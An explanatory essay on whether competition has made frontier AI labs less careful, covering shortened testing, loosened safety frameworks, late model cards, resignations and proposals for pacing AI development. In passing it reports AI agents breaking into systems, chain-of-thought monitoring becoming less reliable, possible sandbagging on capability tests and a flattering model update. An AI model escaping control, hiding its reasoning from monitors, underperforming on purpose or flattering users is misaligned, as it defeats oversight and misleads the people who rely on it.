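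On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the tests. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) adds that they described a less thorough process, with fewer resources for reducing risks. Testers had six months with GPT-4 and sometimes less than a week with newer models, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. "This is when we should be more cautious, not less," one tester said.

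Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness, according to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). Critics also complained that OpenAI ran some tests on earlier versions of a model rather than the one it released. If the company changed the model after those tests, they would miss any fault the changes introduced.

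Four days after the report, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gave a fuller explanation. The company could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it had built automated tests to match this "faster cadence". Experts would still do slower "deep dives" to check that the automated tests were measuring the right things.

This is a reasonable defence of shorter tests for each model. A model released eight weeks after the last one usually differs less from it than GPT-4 did from its predecessor, and a computer can run more test questions overnight than a team of people could in a month. But automated tests cover dangers that somebody has already thought of, and even a small update can introduce a new fault, as the flattering version of GPT-4o did that same month. Total testing time also seems to have fallen. A lab that releases a model every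 eight weeks and tests each for one week spends six or seven weeks a year on testing, compared with 26 weeks for GPT-4 alone.

Better tests also explain only how OpenAI could shorten its testing, not why it wanted to release models so often. According to Windows Central, one tester said OpenAI wanted the models out faster because more people wanted them. Demand isn't quite the same as competition, since a company with eager customers and no rivals would also lose money by waiting. But the timing fits competition. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT had set off the contest for users, and could test the model for six months without much fear that another company would release a better one.

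The strongest evidence from timing concerns a single launch, that of GPT-4o. The Raine family's complaint says that OpenAI cut the model's safety testing to a week so that it could launch a day before Google's presentation. If that is accurate, competition is by far the best explanation for the cut. The general shift to shorter tests probably has several causes, including competition.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have published how much time testers get now. In July 2026 its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in a memo that the demands on safety were still increasing because the company was training models much faster and release cycles "have come down greatly". *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety* quotes the memo as a warning sign, but in the quoted sentence Chen gives no figure for testing time and doesn't mention rivals. A few weeks later, OpenAI delayed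 Astra to secure it, so the company could still take extra time when it thought a model was dangerous enough.

### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

The framework that OpenAI published on 15 April 2025 covers risks of "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It requires sufficient safeguards before the release of any model with "High" capability, and also during development if the model has "Critical" capability.

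OpenAI added a clause about competitors when it updated its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). If another lab releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm that the danger in the world had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI would also have to stay more protective than the other lab, which the framework says is meant "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

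The reasoning behind the clause is sound but incomplete. Suppose 100 criminals try to misuse OpenAI's model and its safeguards stop 90 of them. If 80 of those 90 can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, the safeguards prevent only 10 crimes but burden OpenAI and its honest customers as much as before.

But other labs can use the same argument. If OpenAI relaxes its safeguards to just above those of the least careful lab, a third company can point to both of them and relax its own. The least careful lab then sets the minimum for the rest, even if no lab falls below the one it cites.

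OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff, considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it judges whether safeguards are good enough. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to say publicly when this affects the result. A rival's carelessness could therefore lead OpenAI to approve a weaker safeguard without outsiders knowing.

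Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause the day after it appeared. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues more broadly that the framework is a weak commitment because it barely specifies how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

OpenAI wrote the clause to deal with competitors, but that doesn't show the clause has made the company less careful. OpenAI seems never to have announced an adjustment under it. When the company paused work on Astra in August 2026, it followed a stricter part of the same document, which required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

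### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI. The best-known part of Anthropic's policy was a promise to stop training and releasing more capable models if the necessary safeguards weren't ready. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped that promise.

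| | Before February 2026 | From 24 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | "A public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe | No general promise to pause |
| If rivals are careless | Anthropic could lower its own safeguards | Anthropic need not adopt the stronger safeguards it recommends to the industry |
| If Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model | The general promise applied | It will delay as needed until it can strongly argue that the risk is contained |
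| Stopping governments from stealing the most advanced models | A requirement at higher levels of capability | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Public reporting | Reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards | Also an assessment of overall risk every three to six months |

Anthropic's old promise always had an escape clause, which Williams and Freund trace through successive versions. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely. From October 2024 it could do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The 2026 version starts with weaker requirements, which Anthropic raises if rivals do the same or if it is well ahead, whereas earlier versions started with strong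 requirements that it could lower if rivals didn't match them.

In its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic blames a "collective action problem". If one lab paused while others went ahead, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful labs would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". But Anthropic also wrote in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because of the effects it expected from competition, before it had to choose between pausing and falling behind.

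Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, says in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), that the change was "first and foremost" about fixing design flaws. The old policy implied that Anthropic would have to protect its most advanced models from theft by governments, and its leaders thought such models could arrive within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or doing something with much the same effect. He also thought the old rules distorted the company's judgement. Staff had a reason to find that a model hadn't crossed a threshold, because declaring that it had would trigger very burdensome requirements.

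Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year, so it was not a quick reaction to a rival's launch. He writes that he doesn't think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, which is hard to reconcile with the official explanation. Yet he accepts that a long pause might be a good idea if the rest of the industry could be relied on to do the same. Keeping the promise could take years because of the technical difficulty. A lab without rivals could have waited that long, but competition made the delay unacceptable.

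There is good evidence that competition helped cause this change, because Anthropic included it in its official reasons and even Karnofsky's account is hard to make sense of without it. But Anthropic weakened a promise about the future, and Williams and Freund found that it had not lowered any existing safeguard. They disliked the new policy at first, but came to think that being honest was better than keeping a commitment the company wouldn't follow. They had never thought a pause likely. They still worry that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own rules without publishing more in return.

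Not every loosened rule should count as evidence that labs are racing. In an earlier revision in October 2024, Anthropic extended the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, saying the shorter one had forced teams to test often rather than well. That explanation is believable, and the change might even have improved the tests.

In May 2025, the month it activated its ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees with authorised access. The company said that the dangers in question didn't depend much on such people. Karnofsky adds that stopping them would have been unrealistic "for the amount of time we ended up having". The time was short because of Anthropic's own development schedule, and the company could have postponed its next model instead of narrowing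 the standard. Competition may well have shaped that schedule, but neither explanation mentions rivals.

The written rules are also a poor guide to what a lab does. Williams and Freund note that the February policy removed references to cyber operations. Yet in April Anthropic held back Mythos from the public because of its hacking abilities. Anthropic has also kept revising the policy. It lists three more versions by late May, and a fourth followed on 8 July 2026.

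### Late and missing safety reports

Most frontier labs release each major model with a report, usually called a system card or model card, that describes the tests and their results. In its April 2025 announcement, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release" and listed six earlier products for which it had done so.

Two of those six are less impressive than the list suggests, because OpenAI published the system cards weeks after launch. GPT-4o launched on 13 May 2024, and its card followed 12 weeks later, on 8 August. OpenAI opened its research tool, deep research, to its highest-paying subscribers on 2 February 2025 and published the card on 25 February. The day before making the promise, OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. The word "frontier" therefore gives OpenAI a good deal of room to decide which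 models need a card.

Other labs also made models available in 2025 before publishing model cards for them. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in late March, calling it experimental, and published a model card about three weeks later. Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a card in August.

Because the reports were late, customers and outside researchers had to do without the test results for the first weeks after launch, when they most needed to know what could go wrong. The tests themselves may still have been timely and thorough. The delays suggest that the labs didn't want to hold up a launch until the report was ready. Competition is an obvious reason, especially for xAI, which was trying to catch up. But none of the companies said so, and an understaffed safety team would cause the same delay, so the claim that competition was responsible is plausible but not well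 supported.

Competition may now have less influence on how labs report on their models. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model. OpenAI has since published a Frontier Governance Framework, which it says sets out how its practices match that law and the European Union's rules. Anthropic's new risk reports go further than its past reporting by covering models used only inside the company, if those models pose significant extra risks. However, Anthropic still decides most of what to leave out of the public version, and its policy requires an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits important information.

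### What the graders found

Independent grades give no simple answer either. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies' safety practices. Between December 2024 and December 2025, Anthropic's grade rose from C to C+, OpenAI's from D+ to C+, and Google DeepMind's from D+ to C. Competition may still have made these three labs less careful that year in ways that the panel missed or that other improvements outweighed.

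By contrast, the average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The index scores companies on what they disclose about their data, computing, models and effects on society. Part of the fall may come from new criteria and a different set of companies. Labs also have a commercial reason to hide their methods from rivals, so competition could easily make them more secretive without making their models less safe.

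Both sets of grades depend partly on published documents, so a company can raise its grades by writing a better policy, even if it doesn't follow it. Both 2025 editions also came out before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and before the labs' agents escaped in the summer of 2026.

### What staff have said

People inside the labs can see what the documents leave out, such as how managers react when a test could delay a launch. Several have spoken publicly, and they disagree about how much competition is to blame.

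Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research into training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, he said that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understand them well but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they trust no rival to be as responsible.

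Two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic supported parts of this. Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on AI oversight, said in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. This is direct testimony from a current employee who has little to gain by giving it.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent. He added that the company "is trying its best" but has no plan yet for making a superintelligent AI safe, Curi and colleagues report. Newspapers often quote Hubinger alongside Coxon, but his statement is about how dangerous AI is, not whether labs have become less careful. A lab could be as careful as it was three years ago and still face a much larger risk because its models can do more.

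David Robinson, who explained his resignation from OpenAI in The Atlantic on 3 October, addressed haste more directly. He spent three and a half years at the company and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. He also led the drafting of its current framework, according to iFeng's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), so he knew its rules well. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he wrote that AI companies take far too little care, and that OpenAI moves from one launch to the next too quickly to be cautious.

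But Robinson mainly blamed the company's culture. OpenAI has thrived by trial and error, he wrote, and this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He wants labs to work more like nuclear power plants (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026). If he is right, OpenAI might keep rushing out of habit even if its rivals slowed down. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, blames the labs' weak monitoring of their models on both a "frenetic competitive environment" and the current culture of San Francisco.

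OpenAI replied to Robinson that it continues to improve its safety measures. Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) notes that the company had delayed a model release over safety concerns. Nolan reports that executives at both labs say more generally that safety and capability needn't conflict, because more powerful models usually follow their users' intentions better. They concede that the consequences can be worse when such a model goes wrong.

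Resignations are a biased sample, since contented employees seldom explain publicly why they stay. Fear can bias the sample in the other direction by keeping critics quiet. Shortly before Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying that they had mishandled sensitive information. Nobody has reported a connection with Robinson, and the company may have had good grounds, but the dismissals might still discourage other employees from speaking.

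Critics also point to the number of departures from OpenAI. Heidecke left at the end of July 2026, and Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists three more people who had left safety or ethics roles that year. Heidecke was the fifth or sixth senior safety leader to leave in two years, depending on the count, but a company with 15 such leaders and ordinary turnover of 20 percent a year would lose about six in that time. The reasons people gave for leaving are better evidence than the total. Jan Leike, who led a team on controlling superintelligent AI, wrote on leaving in 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

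OpenAI has also reorganized its safety teams. The Next Web reports that the company dissolved Leike's team in May 2024 and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. In August 2026 the OECD's monitor of AI incidents recorded a report that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team (*OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident*, 2026). Safety staff now belong to the research division, under a vice president for research and safety. OpenAI said it wanted to give them a more direct role in decisions about models and launches. This could work, since people who help build a model can stop a problem earlier than people who inspect it at the end. But it also means that the person in charge of safety reports to the head of research, who is responsible for producing new models quickly.

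### Where the labs have become more careful

The frameworks the labs have loosened also led them to do things they might otherwise have skipped. Karnofsky believes Anthropic's models resist attempts to get help with chemical and biological weapons much better than they would have without the old policy. The work involved many departments, each with other priorities, and the written goal gave them a reason to cooperate. He isn't sure the result was worth all the effort, but Anthropic put that effort into a safeguard while competing hard.

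OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some tests in the summer of 2026 to add monitoring and guardrails, Fortune (2026) reports. These pauses count against the strongest version of the race argument, that no lab can ever stop without losing the race. But both companies were responding to break-ins by their own agents, which they announced about a week apart, so each could pause knowing that its main rival had the same problem. OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on 28 August, Nolan reports, so it didn't slow down for long.

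OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misbehavior when the company uses a model with High hacking ability internally on a large scale. Fortune (2026) reported that after the Hugging Face breach, some experts doubted OpenAI had put these safeguards in place properly. It had reported a similar complaint in February. If the experts are right, OpenAI fell short of its own rules without using the clause about rivals. But that wouldn't show whether competition, culture or a simple mistake was responsible.

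Labs' use of outside evaluators is another sign of greater care, but the evaluators' independence is in doubt. Mills reports concern about some evaluators' close ties to the industry, with which they share investors and funders. Under Anthropic's policy, reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company and shouldn't depend entirely on work from companies like it. The company admits that there are no well-established organisations for this kind of review.

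Better safeguards don't necessarily mean less danger. Suppose a lab's filters stop 90 percent of 100 serious attempts to misuse its model, so 10 succeed. A year later the filters stop 95 percent, but the model is more useful to criminals and attracts 300 attempts, so 15 succeed. Critics could then truthfully say that the safeguards haven't kept up, even though the lab is right that they have improved.

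## What would let a company slow down without losing its place?

A company can slow down and keep its place if its competitors slow down too, or if the extra care brings in enough sales, funding or savings to make up for the delay. In 2026 several leading AI labs asked governments to help them slow down together. Ordinary startups can't expect their competitors to agree to that, so they depend more on customers, insurers and investors to reward the extra care.

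### The labs ask for a brake

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a way to pause AI development worldwide, Axios reports. According to Quartz (2026), co-founder Jack Clark told CNN that his situation was like being in a car with a gas pedal but no brake, and that he might want a brake someday.

The petition "Pacing the Frontier" followed on 28 July. It asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). It did not ask for an immediate slowdown. By early August, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies had signed it, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist (Willison, 2026). Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

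Some signatories want less than the word "slowdown" suggests. Dean Ball wrote that he and most other signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate" (quoted by Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*). On that reading, a lab that could quadruple its speed next year but only doubled it would count as slowing down.

OpenAI checks its models mainly by reading the reasoning they write out before they answer. On 6 September, Pachocki (2026) reported in *An Alien Mind* that this is becoming less reliable, partly because newer models can think well without writing anything down. The best argument he knew for training smarter models quickly was that defenders will need them against other people's dangerous AI. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until labs had shared safety standards, which auditors, government agencies or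 international bodies could enforce.

In the same essay, he wrote that OpenAI was steering its research towards AI that improves AI because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier, though he didn't think greatly speeding up such research was the right choice for the field as a whole. OpenAI had released Astra three days earlier. According to Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, the company reported on the day the essay appeared that its AI agents did 3.1 days of work for every day a person worked. A lab would behave this way if it wanted everyone to slow down but expected nobody to, although it is also easy to call this hypocrisy.

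### What Amodei proposed

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the most detailed plan on 12 September. He gave two reasons for it: AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

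He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He now believes spending an extra year or two studying current models could greatly reduce the risk. He defines pacing as giving labs enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders enough time to confirm it, while training continues.

| Step | What it involves | Who has to agree | Position in early December 2026 |
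|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with employee-like access check safety practices, report incidents and examine how the lab trains its models | Each lab separately | Anthropic has started; OpenAI has committed to it |
| Democratic coordination | Common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Labs and governments in democratic countries | Several proposals, but no agreed limit |
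| Global coordination | An agreement with authoritarian governments, if anyone can verify it | The United States, China and others | A US–China hotline for reporting AI incidents |

The evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). The evaluators alone would do little to slow a lab, but they would make the other steps possible, because a lab in a prisoner's dilemma has no reason to trust a rival's claim to be holding back.

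OpenAI's other promises were mostly about what it would support. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that it would push for mandatory national safety requirements and work with other labs whether or not governments helped. Altman said that progress should be "slower than it otherwise could be", because safety work requires real sacrifices that are worth making. Neither company promised to train or release models at any particular rate.

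In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to Amodei's comparison of the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. He wrote that bank supervisors matter because the government can punish a bank that ignores them. He also pointed out that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

An early test of outside access partly supports both men. METR, a research group that Amodei named as a possible evaluator, used Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much progress was speeding up. Outsiders could hardly have established this from public documents. But Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers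 go faster.

Amodei also thinks careful labs can attract staff. In his November essay, he says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. If he is right that care helps with hiring, it puts a lab at less of a disadvantage than it seems to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they want to fit in.

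The November essay proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the whole frontier. Evaluators can check the first few, but nobody can enforce a speed limit until somebody decides what to measure.

### How to measure a speed limit

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested using Pachocki's idea of measuring progress by perplexity.

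Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The tester shows the model a passage one word at a time (strictly, one piece of a word) and records the probability p that it gave to each word that actually came next. Over N words, the perplexity is

exp[−(1/N)·(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)]

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If a better model gives each one a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. Under the proposal, a lab would need permission to go below an agreed perplexity.

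The measure is attractive partly because it is a single number that an auditor could calculate on text the lab has never seen. It also tracks pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns by predicting text. Pachocki had written that better pretraining makes models smarter even when they don't write out their reasoning, so a limit on perplexity would restrain the kind of intelligence that OpenAI finds hardest to monitor.

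Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic founder, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but he had three objections:

- Perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. A model can become much better at running a long software project while predicting text no better than before. Even in 2022, according to *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, fairly small models predicted text better than people did, though people were far better at most other things.
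- Labs could easily cheat. For example, a lab could blur a model's probabilities slightly, which would raise its perplexity without changing its best guess at any word.
- A limit would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without lowering its perplexity.

The last objection is the most serious, partly because Pachocki warned in his own essay that a model trained hard enough to achieve difficult goals can learn to bend its good principles to reach them. A limit on perplexity alone might encourage this kind of training.

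A broader index such as Epoch AI's would be harder to evade in this way, but labs could train models to do well on its tests or have them do badly on purpose. A limit on computing power would be easier to check, since chips and electricity use leave records, though a better training method gets more from the same chips. Labs would probably have to use several measures and let evaluators look for cheating. The two companies are at least now arguing about how to measure progress, which is more practical than arguing about whether to slow down at all.

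### What the White House Accord requires

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for all AI) is the closest thing the United States has to an agreement among the labs. Companies signed it with President Trump on 29 September. On 3 December the White House set deadlines for carrying it out, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

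These commitments are voluntary, so a company that missed a date would break a public promise but not a law. The deadlines don't limit how fast a lab may train or release models, and they don't apply to Chinese labs or ordinary startups. The companies also have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due.

An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests that it matters who chooses and pays an auditor. Factories there hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported that a dirty plant was clean. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to assign auditors to some factories at random, pay them from a common fund and recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants cut their pollution. If AI companies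 pick and pay their own auditors, as the factories did, the Accord may have the same weakness.

### Who opposes an agreed slowdown

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has pushed back against a coordinated slowdown. ABC News reports that he is more optimistic about AI's future, and that some technology leaders resent the suggestion that their companies can't ensure safety on their own. His opposition is consistent with Meta's acceptance of outside auditors under the Accord, since a company can let others check its work without agreeing to slow down.

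The Trump administration's main worry has been China. In May the president postponed signing an order on AI oversight because he thought it might weaken America's technological lead, Newsday reports. The order he signed in June lets the government examine the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, but only if the developer agrees. A lab that agrees may therefore fall up to a month behind a rival that doesn't.

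The worry about China is reasonable. If American labs are six months ahead and slow to half speed while Chinese labs keep their pace, the lead is gone in a year. It would last longer if Chinese labs progress partly by copying, since a slower leader gives them less to copy. Willison notes that Anthropic wants a crackdown on companies that train their models on large quantities of another model's answers. Amodei would also keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China, and he thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Whether it is depends on its size and on how long the precautions last, and he can't be sure of either.

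Some Chinese commentators fear instead that a slowdown would keep China behind. In September the site Huxiu republished an essay from the WeChat account Bottom-Line Thinking that called the proposed slowdown an "asymmetric brake". The essay argued that a country that is behind will never catch up if it slows down, and that outside audits and compulsory standards would write the leaders' position into law. It also accused Pachocki of wanting to be fastest while asking everyone else to slow down, and said that only his wish to be fastest was likely to come true.

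A slowdown protects the leader more if it reduces every lab's speed than if it sets a ceiling on capability. Suppose one lab scores 170 on Epoch's index, another scores 160, and both gain 14 points a year. If both halve their speed, the second lab stays ten points behind and needs about 17 months to reach the leader's present score, instead of nine. If they agree on a ceiling of 175, the leader reaches it in about four months and the follower in about 13, so the follower catches up unless the leader has shown by then that it can safely go further. Altman and Brockman's proposal is closer to a ceiling, so it would protect the leaders less than the Chinese essay feared and should worry the Trump administration more.

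American critics worry that an agreement to slow down could be treated as a cartel. If car makers agreed to release new models less often, competition authorities would suspect them of trying to keep prices up, and Lawfare warns that antitrust law might condemn an agreed AI pause in the same way. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside the labs that even working together on safety could attract regulators' attention. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination need the government's support.

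Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the labs' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. There is a good case for keeping any exemption narrow, because labs need to share test results and accident reports but not discuss prices or customers. If the government set the limit, the labs would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal with one another.

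Strict rules may also favour large companies. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted in June that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would require every frontier developer to hire at least one independent evaluator. If that cost $5 million a year, it would be less than 0.01% of Anthropic's revenue, but half the revenue of a new lab earning $10 million. A rule that applied only above a certain level of capability or spending would spare most startups, but not one about to challenge the leaders.

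Anthropic's shift in position on other laws makes the accusation somewhat less convincing. In June it wanted a federal law that would override state laws on the safety matters it covered. In November, according to passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mostly set a minimum, that states should be free to go further, and that complying with the federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company that only wanted to shut out competitors would have little reason to ask for more exposure to lawsuits.

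### Whether the labs have slowed down since September

Release dates and test scores show no sign of a slowdown. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 November, no more than 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra. The previous two gaps between its releases were 11 weeks and eight weeks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, about two months after GPT-6 Astra.

The models have also improved faster than before. The top score on Epoch's index rose by 11 or 12 points, from about 162.5 in early June to 174 in early November. At the usual rate of 14 points a year, it would have risen by about six. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

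Labs plan their models months ahead, so promises made in September may not have had time to affect November's releases. Altman's definition of pacing is also hard to test, because nobody outside a lab knows how fast the lab could otherwise have gone. OpenAI does spend computing power on monitoring that it could have spent on research. But if this is pacing, it hasn't yet given society much extra time.

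### What would help an ordinary startup

Slower progress in frontier models would help application startups even though no agreement covers them. If better models arrived every six months instead of every three, a six-week security review would take up a quarter of Verna's product-market fit cycle instead of half. Startups can't slow that progress themselves, but other changes could give them less to lose by waiting or more to lose by hurrying.

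**Liability.** Lawsuits make it more expensive to launch an unsafe product, though they don't reduce the cost of a week's delay. In the earlier testing example, a company would test for 6.4 weeks if it bore half the harm, compared with 3.2 weeks if it bore a tenth. Liability also applies to competitors, so a careful startup's rivals have a reason to slow down even without an agreement. Amodei wants AI companies to pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. He and Mowshowitz both think liability is necessary but can't ensure safety alone.

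The evidence that lawsuits make companies more careful is mixed. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raine family sued, but a startup that couldn't pay a large judgment has much less to fear from one. A 2024 European Union directive requires member states to apply strict product liability to software that goes on sale after 9 December 2026. It will take years to tell whether this makes startups test for longer.

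**Insurance.** An insurer can turn a possible lawsuit years from now into a bill this year, which matters more to a founder with little cash. Suppose a startup has a 5 percent chance each year of a data breach that would cost its insurer $10 million. An annual premium that just covered the expected loss would be $500,000. If six weeks of security work cut the chance to 1 percent, the premium would fall to $100,000, and the $400,000 saving would cover the delay if each week cost less than about $67,000.

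Insurance can reward careful startups only if the insurer can tell them from careless ones. Otherwise both pay the same, and insurance may encourage haste because the insurer covers the loss. Cyber insurers have found ways to tell companies apart. After heavy ransomware losses around 2020, many refused to cover companies that let staff log in with only a password. Insurers have much less experience with AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI risks from ordinary business policies. Startups with the least to lose are also the least likely to buy insurance unless a law or a customer requires it.

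If every company has to pass the same security test before launch, the test takes time but doesn't put anyone behind. Card companies already impose security rules on businesses that accept card payments. An app store, a payment company or a cloud provider could require a startup to show that one customer can't read another's records. That short check would have caught many of the faults in apps made with Lovable.

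A badly written standard could do more harm than good by giving people a false sense of safety. An official test could be as shallow as Lovable's first security scanner, and a company could pass it while exposing its users' data. Standards also go out of date. A list of checks written for ordinary websites would miss an AI agent that a stranger can trick into sending out private files.

Customers can make it safer for a startup to slow down by demanding audits. If a hospital won't buy software until an outside auditor has approved it, a startup can't sell to that hospital sooner by skipping the audit. A six-week review then costs the startup cash but no sales to that customer. This remedy has the best support from the AI industry itself, since Ahmad finds that large companies look for audit trails before they renew a contract.

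Governments can do the same with their own purchases. American federal agencies generally need security approval for the cloud services they use, under the FedRAMP programme, though smaller suppliers have long complained that approval is slow and expensive. Consumers are a much weaker check, since few will read an audit.

**Investors who accept slower growth.** It would cost investors fairly little to keep a delayed startup funded until its next round. In the earlier example, a six-week delay left the startup about two weeks short. If it was spending $75,000 a week, an extra $150,000 would have kept it open. Investors could set that money aside when they first invest, or measure the company's growth from its launch date so that they don't count a month of testing as a month without growth.

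There is little evidence that many investors would fund a slower pace. Kim's remark about reaching $2 million in ten days and the rise in Lovable's valuation after its data exposures both suggest the opposite. A fund that owns shares in dozens of startups can still do well if a few rush and fail, as long as one becomes enormous. Its investors may change their minds if breaches start to destroy whole companies, or if customers stop buying from startups that can't pass an audit. Until then, a founder who wants time to test will usually have to ask for the money before the company needs it, while it is still growing.
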